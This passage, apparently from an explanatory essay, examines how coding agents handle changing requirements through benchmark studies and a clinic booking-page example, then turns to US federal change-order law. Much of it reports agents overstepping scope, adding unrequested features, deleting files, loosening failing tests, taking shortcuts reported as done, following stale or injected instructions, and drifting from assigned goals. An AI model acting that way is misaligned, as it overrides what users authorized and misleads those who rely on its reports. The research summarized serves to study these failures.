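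Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 needed about three rounds of bare rejection to fix as much as they did after one message naming the failed test. So "No e-mail came" should help the booking agent more than "It doesn't work". The manager also doesn't have to be right every time. In a trial with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points.

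In the experiment, the message came from hidden tests that caught every failure they covered. A manager who tries the page after each change would miss some failures, and she may not have time to check it after all twenty requests. Asking a second agent to check the work would save her time, but Cuadron and Gupta found that models were poor reviewers. Seven of the ten models accepted 77 to 95 percent of wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, caught more mistakes but rejected 41 to 58 percent of correct implementations.

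### Code that passes its tests but gets harder to change

Code can also deteriorate while all its tests pass. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files and later has to extend it to five more languages. If the first version assumes Python throughout, the agent has to rewrite much of it. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses its own design and has to build on it in later stages.

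The first measure, structural erosion, shows how far complicated logic has piled up in a few large functions:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Complexity here means the number of independent paths through a function, roughly the number of decisions plus one. Suppose the booking page has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and two functions of 25 lines each with a complexity of 4. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.80. If the agent split the large function into four with a complexity of 5 each, erosion would fall to zero. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

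Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-written projects. The agents' code also deteriorated faster per step, but the two rates are hard to compare because each stage adds a whole feature, while the human steps were randomly sampled points in a project's history.

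No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of stages. This figure was 28.1 percent when the researchers left out the tests from earlier stages.

### Growing code or unchecked mistakes

Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents fail because of unchecked mistakes rather than the quality of the code they write. Orlanski and colleagues' experiments can be used to test this, because they also ran agents with a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, such as needless complexity. If declining code quality caused the failures, agents that wrote cleaner code should have passed more stages.

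| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Stages passed, plain prompt | Stages passed, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The code became much cleaner, but no model passed more stages. The plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop for GPT-5.5. The prompt may also have discouraged models from writing code for unusual cases, which would hide a benefit of the cleaner design. Even so, the result fits the view that erosion was not the main reason for the failures.

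In SlopCodeBench, the share of stages that passed the tests for the main functions fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5 percent at the end. The drop could come from mistakes carried over between stages, the growing code or the changing requirements, and the benchmark can't separate these causes. Researchers could do so by repairing every mistake before the next stage without tidying the code.

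As the code grew in SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. In BOBA-Bench, the growing code may also partly explain why the failure rate rose in chains that were still intact. Most BOBA-Bench projects were small, and the requests named the functions that the tests would call, which left agents less room for bad design than SlopCodeBench did. Unchecked mistakes therefore probably harm correctness more than code growth does over twenty requests in a small project, but nobody has shown that this still holds after two hundred.

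### Requirements that the user withdraws or contradicts

These benchmarks mostly add requirements. SlopCodeBench reruns all the tests from earlier stages, so every earlier requirement stays in force. In BOBA-Bench, by the end of a chain, the developers' later changes had made about a quarter of the earlier tests obsolete, and the grader no longer requires them to pass. An agent can therefore pass even if it adds the new behaviour and leaves remnants of the old.

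In 110 of EvoCode-Bench's 227 rounds, the user changes behaviour required earlier, and new tests check the replacement. In one task, the user first asks for a program that protects data files with one kind of checksum, then replaces the method in round 5 and the record format in round 10. A feature added in the last round can then fail because part of the program still writes the old format.

In the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2 percent of rounds that only extended the program, 31.9 percent of those that adjusted earlier behaviour and 25.0 percent of those that overturned a basic assumption. In rounds 4 to 6, the three rates were almost equal. Shen and colleagues interpret the early difference as a sign that revisions are harder. Part of the difference probably arises because first rounds, which have the highest pass rate, usually have nothing to revise and so mostly count as extensions.

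When a round overturned an assumption, 14.9 percent of failures came from old behaviour that the agent had left in place. Regressions made up 11.2 percent of failures when a round adjusted earlier behaviour and 2.4 percent when a round only added something. In most of the other failures, the agent had not met a current requirement.

Withdrawing a requirement might make later work easier, because the agent has fewer requirements to preserve. But other features may depend on the code that the agent removes. For example, if the manager drops weekly repeat appointments and the agent deletes the calendar function behind them, the reminders may stop working because they used the same function.

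The agent also has to update the tests, as it does when the slot length changes. It should replace the old test for repeat appointments with one that checks that patients can no longer book them. If it relies on the old test, it may put the feature back, and if it only deletes the test, nothing checks that the feature is gone. It should keep the tests for the reminders. It also needs the manager's decision on repeat appointments that patients have already booked.

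## Telling a user's change of mind from the agent's own drift

Suppose the clinic manager comes back to her booking page after a weekend and finds that it now sends reminders, takes card payments and shows a different contact address. She asked for the reminders on Friday. The agent added the payments unasked, and it changed the address because a web page it had read contained an instruction to do so. It also loosened a test that it couldn't pass, which she won't notice by looking at the page. Her first request mentioned none of these changes, so comparing the page with that request doesn't show which of them she wanted.

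Four questions can separate a user's change of mind from the agent's own drift: who originated the change, whether that person had authority over the point, whether anyone recorded the decision, and whether the user would recognize it as hers.

| Change | Origin | Authority | Record | Would she recognize it as hers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page sends reminders | The manager | Yes | Her message and a new line in the specification | Yes |
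| The page takes payments | The agent | None, since she never agreed to them | Only the code | No |
| The page shows a different contact address | Whoever wrote the web page | None | Only the agent's log | No |
| The test for double bookings passes even when two patients get the same slot | The agent | None, since the test stands for her requirement | None that she would see | No |

The payments are scope creep because the manager never agreed to them, not because the idea came from the agent. If the agent had suggested them and she had agreed, they would have become a requirement like any other. Without her agreement, they commit the clinic to handling refunds and card data, which nobody there has thought about.

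The new address may be correct, for example if the clinic is about to move. The agent can use the web page as a reason to ask the manager, but not as permission to make the change. Outsiders can also plant instructions in pages that agents are likely to read, an attack called prompt injection.

Agents often have good reason to alter a test. When the manager revised the slot length, for example, she also authorized the agent to update the old test. She made no such change for double bookings. If the agent had reported that it couldn't prevent them, she could have decided whether to wait for a fix or have the receptionist sort out the clashes by phone.

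Concealed shortcuts seem to be uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small projects that each contained a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. In 12 runs, most of the 14 agent configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. But 12 runs can easily miss an occasional lapse, since an agent that did this one time in ten would have a 28 percent chance of never doing it in 12 runs.

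### Whose instructions count, and which are still current

AI companies publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. It gives no authority by default to text in web pages, quoted documents and tool results. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then to users, although operators can't remove certain protections for users. Claude should treat instructions inside documents or search results as information, not commands.

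Both sets of rules exclude the web page with the new address, but neither specifies who at the clinic may decide what. If the receptionist uses the manager's chat to ask for reminders, the harness will probably present her message as the user's, and the agent has to learn from the manager whether the receptionist may make such decisions.

A user also has authority over what she wants, but not over the facts. The manager can choose the wording of the text messages, but she can't make the service accept 300 characters if its limit is 160. *Low-Cost Assays* tested how agents responded when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code gave six replies and never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Codex went along every time without mentioning it.

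A record helps the agent only if it is current. Many software projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents, which can fall out of date as the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what agents do when the file conflicts with the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, but its new code usually followed the outdated file too. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the existing code to 91.4 percent across both agents.

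Following the file was a reasonable mistake, since the user had presumably approved it at some point. The agent could have avoided it if each instruction had carried a date and the name of whoever decided it. Companies use change orders as written proof that someone with authority approved a change.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund to see whether they would keep to a goal under pressure. The researchers used the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, to tell the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock suited only one goal. During 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news reports and e-mails from employees and stakeholders that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered it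 to switch.

The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80 percent of its available budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers ran each condition with 20 random seeds.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. The weaker prompt had not said whether stakeholders in the fund could influence the strategy, and an e-mail from a stakeholder carries more weight than a stranger's web page, so some of the drift may reflect doubt about who had authority.

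In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to low emissions once the fund reached a certain value. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks after the switch, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it builds every new feature around twenty-minute slots but leaves half an hour in the old reminders.

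Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the profit phase. When they replaced the record with one equally long message that repeated a single token, the agent drifted little, so length alone didn't explain it. Drift increased when they replaced only the agent's earlier replies with random text. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their previous responses, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it could be due to chance.

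In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure experiment with newer models, using the stronger prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the inherited history included a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

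The history in the pressure experiment came from a single GPT-4o mini run, so a history from another run might have misled the models more or less. Most models also recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order. Still, a booking agent often continues work that another agent began. If it inherits a half-built payment system, it may assume that payments are part of the manager's goal.

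Another of their experiments tested the opposite mistake, in which an agent misses a legitimate change. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. Claude usually switched when it used extended reasoning, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. But the researchers didn't announce the change, and everything the model had done so far fitted the old goal. A harness can avoid this by telling the agent when the user has changed the specification.

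Menon and colleagues also gave models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models consistently followed the user. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the two GPT models in following the system prompt, yet it was among the most prone to inherited drift. An agent can therefore rank instructions correctly and still drift from its goal over many steps.

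### Continuing the pattern without checking the request

An agent can also act without using the request. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 moments from the middle of simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, current situation and available actions unchanged. The instructions let the model choose an action or ask the user a question.

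GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3 percent of responses in the household, 36.7 percent in the science experiments and 94.6 percent in the shop. In the household, the rate was 99.7 percent when the history suggested a particular next step, such as opening a cupboard after carrying an object to it. It fell to 28.9 percent when the agent still had to make a choice.

Some of these actions were harmless, because opening a cupboard can be useful whatever the task is, but the right purchase depends on what the user wants. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times, and 920 of those responses included an acknowledgement that the user's requirements were unknown. A second model classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details.

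In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had selected grey curtains before the description disappeared. It noted that the goal was missing, inferred from its own earlier click that the user wanted grey, and bought the curtains. The agent working on the booking page could likewise mistake its own decision for the manager's if its notes include "confirm bookings instantly" without recording who made that decision.

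Liu and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this. A model that learns from recorded examples can often predict the next action from what came before, without reading the task. As the researchers trained seven models on such examples, attention to the task description generally declined. The models also became more likely to repeat the recorded action when the researchers replaced the task with one that the action didn't suit. Having the model restate the task first didn't solve the problem. In one run, a model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put one in a drawer.

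Their remedy, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, changes the training. It uses the model's loss on a recorded response, which is higher the less probable the model finds that response. For each example, the method compares the loss under the original task with the loss under a similar task that asks for something else:

ρ = loss under the other task ÷ loss under the original task

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

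Here ρ₀ is the ratio before training. Suppose a response that selects grey curtains has a loss of 2.0 when the task asks for grey and 3.0 when it asks for red, so ρ₀ is 1.5. If training lowers both losses to 0.4, the model gives the grey response the same probability whichever colour the user wants. The ratio has fallen to 1, and the penalty is 0.3 × log 1.5, or about 0.12, which pushes the model to distinguish between the two tasks.

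On types of tasks not in the training data, the average success rate rose from 42.5 to 47.6 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1 to 52.6 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8 to 40.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B also repeated unsuitable actions less often. Comparing against randomly chosen tasks barely helped, perhaps because a response about curtains is already improbable when the task is unrelated. These are small models, and the researchers didn't test whether the method helps when a user revises a request halfway through.

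### How often coding agents do more than the user asked

A user who asks "Why is this slow?" may want only an explanation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued 100 real sessions from SWE-chat with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

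These counts include edits to comments and documents. A human reviewer who ignored such edits agreed with the automatic judge in seven of ten cases. By that narrower standard, only about 55 percent of the flagged sessions would count. Across this and two other scenarios, the models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a 1-to-10 scale of overreach, so serious cases were uncommon.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents 500 ordinary jobs with opportunities to go too far. In one, the user asks for a folder to be tidied, and the agent may delete a backup file along with the rubbish. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents overstepped, using the same three models in four products:

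| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Average task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 71.6 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 73.5 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 74.8 |

OpenHands asks before it continues, and the same models overstepped far less often there than in the other products, though the OpenHands rates leave out runs that timed out. The models also completed at least as many tasks in OpenHands. The other products ran without their permission checks, so the figures don't show how often agents would overstep with those checks on. When people re-examined 50 runs, they upheld 76 percent of the violations flagged by the automatic rules, and all the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

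Stating the limits of a job can help an agent stay within them. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorized, but it overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs without that statement. In the larger set of scenarios, which also varied in many other ways, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

Agents can also make unrequested changes while producing a correct result. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checked for these in a benchmark of 7,400 tasks, using models from 2025. On coding tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 created unrequested files in 4.7 percent of cases, modified unrelated files in 1 percent and made unnecessary changes to the software environment in 9.8 percent. On tasks such as moving or deleting files, OpenHands with a smaller Qwen model modified unrelated files in 21.5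 percent of cases.

Lim and Neo quote documents in which companies report similar behaviour in their own models. Moonshot described "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3 when the model met minor problems or unclear requests. Anthropic found rare cases of Claude Mythos 5 trying to get around restrictions to achieve a version of the user's goal. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exceeded the user's authorization to keep a task running. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring internal use, which outsiders can't inspect.

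In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, overreach made up a falling share of the mismatches between developers and agents. When the chat showed how an overreach ended, developers had taken over the work in 13.3 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any other kind of mismatch. They may have found it easier to undo the extra work than to explain to the agent what to remove.

### When the agent's drafts shape what the user wants

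The manager may like the payment system once she sees it, and may even feel that she wanted it all along. But people often form preferences only when someone offers them a choice, so her approval doesn't show whether she already wanted the system or the agent created the preference.

Methods for training AI systems usually assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that when preferences can change, these methods may reward a system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want.

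Suppose the manager would initially give 8 out of 10 to a page that starts with doctors and 6 to one that starts with free times. The second page is easier for the agent to build. If the agent shows her only versions of that page for a week, she gets used to it and gives the result a 9. Training the agent on her final rating can reinforce this behavior even if the agent never intends to manipulate her, because 9 is higher than the 8 it would have received for building what she wanted at the start.

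Judging the result by her original preferences would remove that incentive but also give the agent no credit for the slot with any doctor, which she wanted only after seeing a draft. Another option is to use the preferences she would have had without the agent's influence, but nobody can observe those. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for an AI system to serve someone whose preferences change. Each one either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

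One reply is that all advice works this way. An architect's first sketch affects what a client asks for next, and people hire architects partly for ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. An agent that showed no drafts would also influence the manager, because she would be more likely to settle for whatever she could already imagine. On this view, influence is part of the service, and she can still say no.

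This reply shows that influence alone can't be the objection, but it doesn't cover every kind of influence. The manager can ask an architect why he prefers a design, and she can see the reasons for a slot with any doctor by trying to book one. She can't see that an agent left out the page that starts with doctors because the other page was easier to build. Her freedom to refuse is also worth less if she doesn't know what she is refusing. It is useful to check whether she would still approve of the change if she knew how the agent brought it about and which alternatives it left out.

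The agent can make that check easier by showing her drafts that differ on the point in question and recording which ideas were its own. It should also propose large additions before it builds them. She can easily turn down a proposal to let patients pay online, but once the agent has built a working payment system, she may keep it just to avoid throwing it away.

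## Statements of work and change orders in human contracts

If a web design firm had added card payments to the clinic's booking page without asking, the manager could have refused to pay for the addition. Firms therefore try to get a client's written agreement before they do extra work. Companies and governments have detailed rules for agreeing on such changes, because neither the client nor the firm can foresee everything a project will involve.

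### What the parties agree at the start

The statement of work is the part of a contract that sets out what the supplier will deliver and how the client will decide whether to accept it. If the clinic hired a firm to build the page, a short one might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Deliverable | A web page where patients choose a doctor, pick a free half-hour slot and receive a confirmation by e-mail |
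| Exclusions | Payments, reminders and changes to the phone system |
| Assumption | The clinic supplies the doctors' working hours by 1 June |
| Acceptance criteria | A test patient can book a slot, gets the e-mail within five minutes and can't book a slot that someone else has taken |
| Schedule and price | Delivery by 30 June for $6,000 |
| Changes | Only the clinic manager can order them, in writing |

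The acceptance criteria help settle who pays when something is wrong. If no e-mail arrives, the page has failed a criterion, and the firm repairs it at its own expense. If the manager wants twenty-minute slots, the page has met the criteria, and the clinic pays for the change. If the page shows a free slot on a public holiday and the two sides dispute who should pay, the firm could point out that the manager was supposed to supply the working hours.

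If the contract had no process for changes, the clinic would have to persuade the firm to renegotiate. The firm could then ask a high price, since replacing it halfway through would be slow and expensive for the clinic. Many contracts avoid this by letting the client order changes through a written, authorized instruction, called a change order, and giving the supplier a right to more money and time in return.

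### The US federal changes clause

US federal agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price* is the standard changes clause for fixed-price supply contracts, with alternative wording for services. It works as follows:

1. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign and change the contract for the government, issues a written order. The supplier doesn't have to consent.
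2. The order has to stay within the general scope of the contract and concern a listed subject. For goods, these are the specifications of items made specially for the government, the method of shipping or packing, and the place of delivery. For most services, they are the description of the services, the hours or days of work, and the place.
3. If the order raises or lowers the supplier's costs or the time it needs, the officer makes an "equitable adjustment" to the price, the schedule or both.
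4. The supplier has 30 days from receiving the order to claim an adjustment. The officer may accept a later claim until the final payment.
5. If the two sides can't agree on the adjustment, they settle it through the contract's disputes procedure. Meanwhile, the supplier has to carry on with the changed work.

The last step separates the decision about the work from the argument about money. If a federal clinic orders twenty-minute slots and the firm asks for $900 but the clinic offers $500, the firm still has to build the slots while they argue. The adjustment also covers work that the order didn't mention, so if the new slot length delays the firm's user guide, the clinic has to allow for that too.

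For professional services, the clause also bars suppliers from charging for extra services without prior written authorization. Under this rule, a firm that added card payments on its own initiative could not charge for that work.

Two versions of the clause are in use. The codified text dates from August 1987. The council that writes the FAR published a shorter model text after an executive order in April 2025 called for a simpler regulation, and agencies can use the model text before it becomes a permanent rule. In *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-09) for FAR Part 43*, Courtney tells staff at the Department of Homeland Security to follow the new text on contract changes instead of the codified one. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the council's model texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

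The council has begun to propose permanent rules. But Part 43, which covers contract changes, was not among the 20 parts listed in FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process* or the 16 parts in the second round in September 2026. The 1987 wording therefore remains in the code, while most new contracts probably contain the 2025 wording.

The two versions differ little. The Homeland Security text of the fixed-price clause allows changes within the "scope" of the contract instead of its "general scope". This is probably only a shortening, because two of the alternatives for cost-reimbursement contracts in the same document still have "general scope". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that no statute requires the changes clauses. The council kept them almost unchanged even though its task was to remove rules that no statute required.

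Under the model text of Part 43, *FAR Overhaul*, only contracting officers may change a contract for the government. Other staff may not give the supplier the impression that they have this authority, or encourage work that would need a contract change. The officer should agree on a price with the supplier before issuing a change, unless that would harm the government's interests. If costs could rise significantly and there is no time to negotiate a price, they should at least agree on a maximum price where practical.

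If the officer and the supplier agree on the whole adjustment in advance, they sign a single document. Otherwise the officer issues the change order alone, and both sides later sign a second document with the new price or schedule. The second document should include a release, in which the supplier gives up further claims arising from the same facts.

### Informal orders and orders that go too far

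Clients often change the work without issuing a change order. Suppose a contract requires two coats of paint, and the contracting officer tells the painter by phone that it requires three. Even if she believes this, she has added work. Lawyers call this a constructive change, meaning an informal instruction or interpretation that has the effect of a change order.

Under the changes clause for larger fixed-price construction contracts, which Courtney reproduces, an oral instruction from the contracting officer that causes a change counts as a change order if the supplier gives written notice. The notice has to state the date, circumstances and source of the instruction, and that the supplier regards it as a change order. The supplier can't recover costs incurred more than 20 days before the notice, unless the government's specifications were defective. If the painter starts the third coat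 on 1 March and gives notice on 31 March, he can't recover costs from before 11 March.

*FAR Overhaul* sets out a similar exchange for contracts in general. A supplier that notices an unwritten change must notify the government in writing as soon as possible. The government can then confirm the change, cancel it or reply that it sees no change. This keeps the two sides from working for weeks on different assumptions.

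A change order can also be too large for the changes clause to cover. A cardinal change alters the work so much that it amounts to a different contract. US courts treat ordering one as a breach, so the supplier may refuse the work and claim damages. The number of changes doesn't by itself determine whether a change is cardinal. In *Wunderlich Contracting Co. v. United States* (1965), a contractor had built a hospital under dozens of change orders. The Court of Claims found no cardinal change because the hospital was essentially the one described in the contract, although it took longer and cost more to build.

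By this standard, twenty-minute slots are an ordinary change to the booking page. Turning the page into a system for patients' medical records would probably be a cardinal change. The letter to patients is outside the scope of a contract for a booking page, even though it is a small job.

### Why it can pay to leave a contract incomplete

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every possible situation. People can't foresee them all, and writing a term for each one they do foresee takes time. Some terms would also be useless, because no court could check whether the parties had kept to them.

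Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, drew on facts about private construction to model how much a buyer should spend on a more complete design to avoid gaps, and how it should pay the contractor. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to keep costs down, but each change means negotiating a new price. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, which makes changes easier to agree on but gives the contractor less reason to economize.

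An example with invented figures shows how these effects combine. Two projects are the same size, but one is simple and the other is complex. A contractor on a fixed price saves $10,000 that a cost-plus contractor would spend. Each change costs $3,000 in negotiation and delay under a fixed price, but $500 under cost-plus. For the simple project, a full design costs $2,000 more than a rough one and reduces the expected number of changes from four to one. For the complex project, it costs $30,000 more and reduces the expected number from sixteen to eight. The table adds up the avoidable costs.

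| Contract and design | Simple project | Complex project |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, full design | $5,000 | $54,000 |
| Fixed price, rough design | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Cost-plus, full design | $12,500 | $44,000 |
| Cost-plus, rough design | $12,000 | $18,000 |

The simple project does best with a full design and a fixed price, and the complex one with a rough design and cost-plus. This agrees with Bajari and Tadelis's finding that complexity favours cost-plus. The result depends on renegotiation being expensive. If a change cost $500 under either contract, a fixed price and a rough design would cost only $8,000 on the complex project, and cost-plus would lose its advantage.

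*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates the adaptation costs of changes to highway paving contracts. These are the costs of the disruption and bargaining that a change causes, on top of the price of the extra work. The estimates range from 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. An earlier version of the study put the average at about ten percent and found that contractors' private information and local market power distorted prices much less than adaptation costs did.

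Nobody records these costs directly, so the researchers inferred them from the bids, assuming that firms bid higher when they expect trouble from changes. The estimate depends on their model of how firms bid. If the model is right, buyers pay for expected changes in the original price, even on a project where few changes occur. The percentage may not apply to software, where a change doesn't leave a road crew and its machines waiting.

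An executive order of April 2026 made fixed prices the default for US federal contracts, as Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026) explains. According to the National Law Review, agency heads must now approve certain large contracts that use other arrangements, with a written justification. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would make the preference for fixed prices permanent.

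The Department of War still considers cost reimbursement appropriate for the research and development of major systems, and Bajari and Tadelis's theory supports using it for such projects. If agencies use fixed prices for other complex projects, the theory implies that they will spend more on design, renegotiation or both. Supporters of the order could reply that cost-plus contracts waste more than Bajari and Tadelis assume, which would change the $10,000 figure in the example.

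### A change order for the booking page

The clinic manager can use a change order with an agent too. Suppose the page is already live when she asks for twenty-minute slots. The agent could write her remark up like this:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Change order 3, Friday, 14:10 |
| Ordered by | The clinic manager |
| Origin | Her own remark after trying the page |
| New requirement | Slots last twenty minutes |
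| Replaces | The half-hour slots in her first request |
| Stays the same | Choice of doctor, first free slot with anyone, Wednesday closing, confirmation by e-mail |
| Work affected | Database, calendar, reminders and tests |
| Existing appointments | Patients keep their times, so the appointment from 9:30 to 10:00 blocks the 9:20 and 9:40 slots |
| Estimate | 40 minutes of the agent's time, $6 in usage fees and 15 minutes for the manager to check the result |
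| Acceptance | A doctor who works from 9:00 to 13:00 and has no appointments shows twelve free slots. A test booking still produces an e-mail. The test for half-hour slots no longer applies. |
| Approved | The manager, 14:20 |

The manager only has to read this and approve it. The entry on existing appointments is probably the most useful to her, because she may not have thought of the patients who have already booked. If she would rather move their appointments, she can say so before the agent changes the database.

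For a new button colour, the agent can skip the eleven entries and add one line to the specification with the date and the manager's name. The full form is worth filling in when a change affects several parts of the work or people outside the project.

### What carries over to agents

Contract rules about who can authorize changes apply most directly to agents. The manager can tell the agent that the receptionist may change the wording of reminders, but that only the manager may decide which patient data the page collects. An agent that splits the job among other agents needs the same rule, because a suggestion from one of them is not an order from the manager. The federal rule on staff who appear to have authority but don't is a useful precedent for cases where the receptionist types in the manager's chat.

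The practice of recording changes also applies to agents, but a human supplier does it partly because it may not get paid for the changes otherwise. An agent loses nothing by doing extra work without recording it, so the harness has to require the record.

Agents can also use the procedure for unwritten changes. If the manager asks why patients can't book on Saturdays, she may want Saturday appointments or only an explanation. The agent can answer that her request covered Monday to Friday and ask whether she wants to add Saturdays. She can then confirm the change, decline it or say she was only curious. These options are similar to the government's three possible replies. The agent doesn't need the 20-day limit because it isn't claiming back any costs.

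Contracts also require a new estimate when the work changes. An agent can give one before it starts the changed work, and the manager can set a limit. Courtney reproduces the federal clause for cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the supplier doesn't have to work beyond the agreed limit on costs or funds until the contracting officer raises it in writing. An agent with a spending limit could likewise stop, report what remains and ask for more. It should then record what the change actually took, so the manager can judge how far to trust its next estimate.

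As in human contracts, a request outside the original scope is a reason to start afresh. If the manager asks for a medical records system, the agent should write a separate specification rather than amend the one for the booking page. The agent can ask her where the boundary lies, because no court would have to decide it.

### What doesn't carry over

Much of the federal procedure exists because buyer and supplier want different prices. According to *FAR Overhaul*, officials who expect a change to affect the price must leave their estimate off the supplier's copy of the form, presumably so that the supplier can't use it in bargaining. An agent has no price to defend, so it can show the manager its full estimate, and neither of them needs a release from later claims.

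The company that sells the agent still has a financial stake in rework. It makes money from rework if it charges for usage, much as under a cost-plus contract, and loses money if it charges a flat subscription. This doesn't mean the agent will pad or skimp on its work, but it gives the manager a reason to compare the agent's estimates with the bill.

Formal change orders are also less worthwhile when rework is quick. An hour of paperwork is a small part of the cost when a road builder has to bring back a crew, but ten minutes of paperwork takes longer than the two minutes an agent needs to move a form field. In terms of Bajari and Tadelis's model, the user pays for what the agent uses and doesn't have to negotiate a price for each change, which favours starting with a rougher design.

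A price also makes clients think about whether they want a change, though the government software customer described earlier paid for many changes it valued very little. When an agent does the work, an estimate that includes the manager's own checking time can partly replace the restraint that a price provides.

Finally, a supplier that ignores an order can lose its payment or be sued. Neither penalty applies to an agent, so the manager has to rely more on tests, permissions, and whatever terms the agent's provider has accepted.

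### Incomplete contracts between people and AI systems

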